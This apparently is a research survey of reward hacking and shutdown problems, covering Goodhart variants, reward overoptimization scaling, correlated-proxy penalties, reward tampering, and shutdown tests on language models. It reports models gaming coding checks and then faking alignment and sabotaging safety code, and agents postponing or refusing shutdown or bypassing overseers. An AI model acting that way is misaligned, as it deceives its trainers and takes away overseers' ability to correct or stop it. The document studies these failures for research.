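In a December 2017 post, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. David Manheim helped him turn the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which defines each mechanism and gives a one-line model for most of the subtypes.

| Kind | What breaks the link between proxy and goal | Example |
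|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise | Any measure equal to the goal plus random error |
| Extremal | Extreme values lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit |
| Causal | An intervention moves the proxy without moving the goal | A teacher who changes the grades |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with other goals, exploits the proxy | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

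The regressional kind is the simplest, and the paper describes it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. None of the entries is a theorem, and the paper reports no experiment. Other researchers later provided proofs. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing a measure is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it.

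### Measuring overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues had already plotted the true reward rising and then falling for language models trained to write summaries in 2020, but human judgements were too expensive for detailed measurement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and tracked the gold score.

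Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score, set to zero at the start, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization undoes them. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at $d = 2$ (4 nats), or the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would be gone at $d = 4$ (16 nats), or the best of about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula for this curve probably fails near the origin, where the slope is infinite.

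They chose these forms after trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-$n$ form using only data up to $n = 1{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the new data well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and the decline was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Of the two policy sizes tested, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

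Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. The methods looked much more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

The main experiments used no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but produced no measurable gain in the gold score at the same divergence. Training stopped improving earlier, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves in each update. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

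The gold model is also a limitation, because it only measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. It can't show whether those labels match what people want. If a labeller picks an answer that only looks right, that answer still counts as right in the gold score.

### What Gao and colleagues took from the theory

After fitting the curves, Gao and colleagues interpreted them with the Goodhart taxonomy. For the regressional kind, they proved a formula for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected

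$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the share is 0.8. Noise of this kind wastes some of the effort, but the gold reward keeps rising. The measured gold reward fell, so either the noise was of another kind or something else was happening.

They attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length even where extra length no longer helps. They linked $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart, and thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial Goodhart.

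The taxonomy was useful here because it distinguished a loss that only slows progress from one that reverses it. But the reward models, the curves and the prediction at $n = 60{,}000$ would have been the same without it. The noise formula, a form of regression to the mean, is much older than the 2018 paper.

In the same discussion, Gao's team said that a reward model that ignores relevant features resembles the case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and that the toy environments in the 2020 paper had produced very similar curves. They did not check whether their reward models omitted attributes or whether the theorem's conditions held. A test could train several proxies, each omitting one known attribute, and see whether the true reward falls only where that attribute competes with the others for resources.

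### From unhackable rewards to correlated proxies

The link between definition and method is clearer in work that began by defining reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward, *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and optimizing the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

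They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot doesn't choose rooms at random.

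That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The true reward averages 1.5 and the proxy averages 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

The main theorem generalizes this. A policy's expected reward is the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, summed over all states and actions. Each reward function is a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. When all randomized policies are allowed, two of them differ by such a change, so an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant. The same is true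 when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. However, useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, as in the cleaning example.

Skalse and colleagues considered their definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only problem is a complicated policy, unlikely to be found in training, that has a low proxy reward and a high true reward. A hackable proxy also may never lead to hacking. They acknowledged that people had usually avoided hacking in practice, and cited a study by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

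Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, responded to that strictness with a new definition of reward hacking. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour, so the definition uses a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that this policy visits, but they may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

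This definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy can reach,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions they visit. The bound follows from splitting the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a part uncorrelated with that reward. A policy can raise the uncorrelated part only by changing its occupancy measure, and $\chi^2$ limits the possible gain.

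With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the lower bound is $-0.25$, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem therefore suggests maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare event more likely. If a policy raises an event's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore prevents many of the large increases in the probability of rare events that a small KL limit would allow.

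### The chi-squared penalty in five environments

The researchers needed a second network to estimate the occupancy measures, because computing them directly is infeasible in a large environment. They called the resulting algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) and tested it in five environments.

In the traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin for simulated diabetes patients. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The RLHF experiment followed Gao's design, with a large reward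 model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and each penalty has its best strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
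| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy every time. The new penalty, which is on visited states, helped most in the glucose task, where small changes in each insulin dose add up to very different blood sugar levels. A penalty on actions stays small in that case because each dose is close to what the base policy would give.

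The results are stronger evidence for penalizing visited states than for choosing chi-squared over KL. In the pandemic experiment, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states. In RLHF, an assistant that gives a single reply has no later states to reach, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and only the divergences can be compared. Chi-squared improved the result there by 0.13 points, which is within the variation between runs of the KL version. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the two kinds of penalty to matter more for assistants that hold long conversations or use tools.

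Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, pointed out that these numbers came from choosing the penalty strength with the highest true reward, which nobody can measure in a real application. They kept the 2024 definition, and their policy maximizes its return under the worst reward function with a given correlation to the proxy. This worst case has an exact formula, and the resulting objective is again a proxy reward minus a chi-squared term, with a correction for the proxy gain.

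In the same five environments, they trained with assumed correlations from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and roughly competitive true rewards. Some of that advantage is expected, since their method optimizes the worst-case return. More surprisingly, they found that the original ORPO had trained its second network too little, and some of its policies still entered regions that the base policy never visited. More training reduced these visits.

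Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost part of its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training, another instance of the omitted-attribute problem.

### Tampering and causal diagrams

In *reward tampering*, an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory where the reward is stored. Between 2019 and 2021, Tom Everitt and various co-authors analysed it with *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, facts about the world and the agent's utility, joined by arrows from cause to effect.

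In a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a fact only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that fact to the utility. If an agent's action can change a rater's beliefs, and those beliefs affect its reward, such a path exists, and deceiving the rater may increase the reward. One remedy in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) is for the agent to judge future outcomes with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the future one.

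Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned a related idea into a training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step the agent takes one action but receives approval for another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but makes any feedback at that step read 10. Under ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent chooses each action half the time, the feedback reads 10 half the time, whichever action is being evaluated. Working then receives an average approval of 5.5 and tampering 5, so training favours working.

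The researchers proved a result of this kind for a class of corruptions and tested the method in three-dimensional simulated worlds where tampering was possible. Their work builds more directly on the corrupted-reward model of 2017 than on the diagrams. It extends that model's formal setting and uses the 2017 paper's main proposed solution, decoupling feedback from the agent's present situation. Everitt, Krakovna and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

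Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to address multi-step reward hacking. The method trains each step only on its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step is good for the long term. In one test, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it for writing tests that are too easy. Under MONA, later success at passing the tests does not reinforce the way the model wrote them, so this two-step plan has no advantage, even if the overseer does not recognize the trick.

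In a causal diagram, MONA removes the path from an early action through its later consequences to the reward used to train that action. The diagram explains the method clearly, but the training rule and the measurements don't depend on it. MONA also gives up some useful behaviour, because the agent can't discover a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps.

### Reward hacking in production-style training

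MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but unexpectedly it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its trainers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research code. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but problems remained when it acted as an agent.

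The experiment didn't depend on any of the formal accounts. The researchers had to know that a program that checks code can accept bad code, but anyone who trains coding models can see that. They could count instances of cheating directly, without a definition that compares all possible policies. The term "reward hacking" is also older than these accounts, since Everitt and colleagues trace it to a 2005 book by their co-author Marcus Hutter.

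The accounts also didn't predict the main finding. They describe how a policy can score well and do badly on what the reward was supposed to measure, but they don't model how learning to cheat on one task changes behaviour on another. That question is closer to goal misgeneralization, although there the training reward is correct ("Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization experiments"). Skalse's theorem gave reason to expect that the coding rewards would be hackable, but it applies to nearly every proxy, so the researchers couldn't have used it to identify which environments to worry about.

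### Grades

Researchers used the 2017 model of corrupted reward channels directly in a small area. The decoupled approval experiments, which involved several of the same researchers, extended the model and its idea of decoupled feedback. The wider study of reward hacking in language models did not use the 2017 model.

The Goodhart taxonomy is a later explanation, because Gao and colleagues used it to interpret curves they had obtained without it. The theorem on omitted attributes is also a later explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gao and colleagues noted a resemblance to the theorem, and the overoptimization of summaries was already visible in the year the theorem appeared.

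Causal influence diagrams contributed a problem to later experiments, namely whether an agent gains by influencing its own feedback. Decoupled approval and MONA both address this problem, but their training rules can be stated and run without a graph.

The 2022 definition of reward hacking also mainly gave the work on correlated proxies a problem to solve, and that work replaced the definition with its own in 2024. The 2024 definition shaped methods directly, since the chi-squared penalty comes from its theorem and the 2026 method comes from the same correlation condition. Huang and colleagues separately proposed a chi-squared penalty for RLHF in 2024, so the penalty did not depend on this line of work alone.

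## Shutdown models and shutdown tests on language models

Reward hacking would matter less if people could always stop a system that did it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments. The main worry about this plan is instrumental convergence. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it complete the task.

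In 2015 and 2016, theorists formalized this worry in work on corrigibility, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game. Years later, other researchers began to test whether language models stop when someone tells them to.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four requirements from the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

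One proposal the paper examined, *utility indifference*, compensates the agent for whatever utility it loses by shutting down. Suppose a robot expects 10 units of utility if nobody presses its shutdown button and 0 if somebody does, so it would gain by disabling the button. If the designers add a bonus of 10 to every outcome in which someone presses the button, the robot expects 10 units either way and gains nothing by disabling the button.

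The bonus has to be exact. With a bonus of 8, the robot would still rather prevent the press, and with 12 it would try to press the button itself. Even with a bonus of 10, it has no reason to repair a loose wire in the button, so it fails the requirement about repairs. It could also cut the button's cable for a tiny advantage, such as a shorter route. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write that, at best, this approach makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

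The approach also assumes that the designers know the agent's utility function and can add terms to it. A language model has no written utility function, so the nearest equivalent would be changing its training reward.

### Interruptions during learning

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems on safe interruptibility concern an agent that is still learning. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a laboratory, worth 10, or go the long way round, worth 6. Half the times it enters the laboratory, the staff make it turn back, and the trip is worth 0. A learner that averages these outcomes values the shortcut at 5 and starts going the long way round. The staff have taught the robot to avoid places where people interrupt it, although they only wanted to pause it.

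*Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning don't have this problem. They value a step by the best action available afterwards, even if the robot then did something else. The best action in the laboratory is to carry on, so entering it keeps its value of 10, and the interruptions affect only the robot's estimate of turning back. *On-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa use the action that followed, even if it was forced. Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods can still learn the optimal policy for the original reward, as long as interruptions are not too frequent, and showed how to modify Sarsa to do the same.

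The proof covers what an agent learns from interruptions, but not whether an agent that already understands its off switch will plan around it. The proof is also an awkward fit for language models, because the reinforcement learning algorithms usually used to train them, such as PPO, are on-policy.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their game, the robot can take an action at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning ("Reward modelling and the theory of cooperative reward learning").

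Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$ on average. If the person always judges correctly, she blocks the action whenever it is bad, and waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The robot therefore gains an average of 2 by leaving the off switch working.

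Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 5\,e = 6 - 8e,$$

which falls to 4 when $e$ is 25%. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her. The threshold depends on how confident the robot is:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
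|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.00 | 6.00 | 25% |
| 80% | 7.00 | 8.00 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.25 | 9.50 | 2.6% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

The paper's first theorem is that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But a robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to wait only if the person never errs.

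Both results require the robot to treat the person's decision as evidence about what she wants. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting could never be better than both acting and shutting down.

In the paper's own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement. With $\beta = 5$, she allows the +10 action 88% of the time and the −5 action 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.75 in the 60% case, still more than acting at once. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from waiting is

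$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the first term, but only to the extent that the person's decisions track the action's value. The second term is the loss from letting her overrule a guess that is right on average. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about its task, and its passenger has poor judgement, so few parents would want it to offer the child an off switch.

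In the paper's calculations, the robot delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model covers only one decision, with the person as the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what the person wants elsewhere, and then decide whether to act.

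### When the AI has information the person lacks

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may then avoid being switched off even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she is running, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

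| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and no other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares the user's interests exactly still bypasses her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes.

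The assistant can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to what the user knows, and it never needs to wait if the user's observations add nothing to what it knows. Giving the user more information can nevertheless make the optimal assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, it always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one of the two types of code without asking when she sees the whole number.

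Limited communication can also reduce deference, but waiting becomes optimal again if the assistant can report everything it sees. These are existence proofs based on particular examples, so they don't show how often information would backfire in practice. They also keep the original game's assumption that the assistant loses nothing by consulting the person. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results require this assumption.

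### The Oversight Game and two trained language models

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the off-switch game to many steps and trained language models to play it. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The overseer can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee, so the AI must submit to oversight voluntarily.

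Their central theorem applies to *Markov potential games*, in which a single shared function measures what each player gains by changing its own policy. If the human also gets no separate benefit from the AI asking more often, the AI can't hurt the human by switching from asking to acting alone whenever the switch benefits the AI. The experiments gave both players the same reward, which makes this conclusion true by definition.

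In the main experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the roles of AI and overseer. The 144 scenarios involved an assistant using tools to follow vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade with no amount given. The shared reward penalized harm, asking and overseeing. After training, the AI asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The overseer's rates were 99.8% and 2.7%.

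This shows that the two models can learn to coordinate when each adjusts only its own behaviour. It is weaker evidence about human oversight, because no people took part and the researchers marked the risky steps and set the penalties in advance. Overman and Bayati also left out the main feature of the off-switch game, the AI's uncertainty about human preferences, and their framework does not try to learn those preferences.

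### ShutdownMod

Researchers had already reported that some language models resist or interfere with shutdown to finish a task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) wanted a test that could use many kinds of realistic work. They took recordings of AI agents doing tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding assistants.

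The team used 50 tasks or sessions from each dataset, six versions of the request, and ten positions in each recording. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain instruction to stop, a production emergency, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget.

In all of these tests, the model could ask for a signature check to confirm that the shutdown request came from its trusted operator. It could also stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or continuing the task as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

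Before adding the signature check, the team ran the same requests as plain text, with 300 responses per model on each of the two benchmarks. They also tested whether the agent would wrongly stop when it read a shutdown request planted in task data, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. The table gives non-compliance as a percentage, except in the last column.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check | Stopped for a planted request |
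|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 1 of 32 |

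Without the check, non-compliance was higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Some of this non-compliance is arguably sensible. Fable 5 ignored many unverified requests on Terminal-Bench but also ignored nearly all the planted ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both. A low rate of non-compliance can therefore mean that a stranger could easily stop the model. However, comparing runs with and without the check doesn't isolate the value of verification, because the runs without it also lacked a named operator and a reminder to verify.

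The reasons models gave for not complying, as categorized by a separate model, varied by dataset. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, which appeared in 39% of non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, the model put the task ahead of the request. Kimi, for instance, took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, 52% of non-compliant responses gave no justification. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

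Doubt about the source of the request can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In 18.5%, however, the model agreed to stop and didn't mention unfinished work, but chose the action for postponing. The scoring rules count this as resistance, but it may be closer to selecting the wrong action by mistake.

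The timing of the interruption also mattered, but its effect differed between the benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the rate rose from 0.3% in the earliest tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, where more models wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

Recognizing a test could also change how a model behaves. Two other language models rated how much each transcript looked like an evaluation, from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher with the shutdown exchange included, and the SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, similar to real deployment transcripts. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use, but they don't include a version without the signature check.

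The tests measure whether a model obeys a shutdown request it has already received. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would pass, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. They also gave each model its goal in the conversation, so the results don't show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had acquired in training.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

An agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop may be protecting itself, or it may have misunderstood which instruction comes first. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for the second explanation. The team adapted an environment from the nonprofit Palisade Research in which a model working through maths problems sees a notice that asking for the next problem will shut it down. After a shutdown, the model can't submit its answers.

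Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately went ahead with the shutdown in only 7% of 1,000 runs. The figure rose to 84% when the team told it in advance to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they also stated that shutdown took priority over the maths. It stayed at 100% when the team told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, a condition in which a drive to survive should have been most visible. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clarified instructions. All three models complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task.

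Gemini's written reasoning supported the same explanation. In 33% of the non-compliant runs, it included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A commenter on the write-up compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that getting round the warning is the real challenge.

Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown should take priority over everything else. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own, which it took as further evidence that small differences in wording matter.

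In another objection, a commenter accepted the team's results but not its interpretation, arguing that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, an explicit order works because current models give even more weight to following instructions, but developers can't write such an order for every harmful shortcut that a more capable system might find. The reply was that this is only a narrow form of self-preservation, tied to a task the user assigned, and much less worrying if people can override it with a sentence.

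The disagreement is mostly about what counts as self-preservation. The experiments are good evidence that these models did not value survival above clear instructions. They don't show that a model will give up a task when nobody has stated the priorities, and users rarely anticipate every conflict. The team accepts this point and describes the danger as one of accidents. The ShutdownMod results suggest that making clear who a request comes from doesn't entirely remove the problem either, although the instructions there offered postponement and refusal as options.

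### What would test the off-switch game

The off-switch game predicts that an agent will defer more when it is less sure what a person wants, and less when the person is more likely to choose wrongly. An experiment to test this would have to vary both quantities. For instance, researchers could give a language model a choice with the payoffs in the first table and tell it how often the user has approved bad actions and blocked good ones. They could then check whether the model stops deferring at an error rate of about 25% when it is 60% confident, and at about 3% when it is 95% confident.

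A model might pass by doing the arithmetic in its prompt, so a better test would let it learn the user's reliability from experience. The test would also need to consider an alternative explanation, that the model is simply obeying instructions. This would explain its behaviour better than the game does if it deferred to everyone at the same rate.

ShutdownMod varied the model, the task, the wording, the timing and the signature check, but it did not vary either of these quantities. Checking a signature establishes who sent the request, but not whether the sender has good judgement. The Oversight Game experiments held the overseer's abilities constant, and their framework did not include uncertainty about preferences.

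Google DeepMind's clarified instructions come closer to testing the game, because they changed what the model had reason to believe about the user's wishes. Compliance rose as those wishes became clearer. This need not contradict the game, because the instructions told the model directly that the user preferred shutdown to having the maths finished, which in the game's terms lowered the expected value of continuing. A proper test would hold that value fixed and vary only the model's confidence in it.

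In the introduction to the ShutdownMod paper, Biyani and colleagues cite theory, from Omohundro's 2008 argument to the power-seeking theorems, as a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. In the related-work section, they cite safe interruptibility and the off-switch game among proposed ways to remove the incentive to resist. The requests, scoring rules and 63,000 tests would be the same without the theorems. The method draws more on earlier evaluation work, especially LURE, a technique that replays realistic conversations so that tests are harder to recognize.

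### From Thornley's theorem to a training reward

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher and co-author of ShutdownMod, has also worked on a method that depends much more on theory. His 2024 paper on the shutdown problem considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, predicts its own later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. As Thorstad explains, it follows that the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

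Thorstad thinks this shows less about real shutdowns than it seems to, because the model contains no request from a person. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that an emphatic request to shut down is likewise evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may change its preference when it hears one. The reasoning is similar to that of the off-switch game. It applies only if the agent cares about those wishes, which is one of the things the theorists doubt.

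The theorem still suggests that designers could try to prevent tampering by building an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes. Pressing the button usually shortens the agent's run, so Thornley proposed that agents should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may prefer three coins to two in a five-step game, but it has no preference between three coins in five steps and one coin in two steps.

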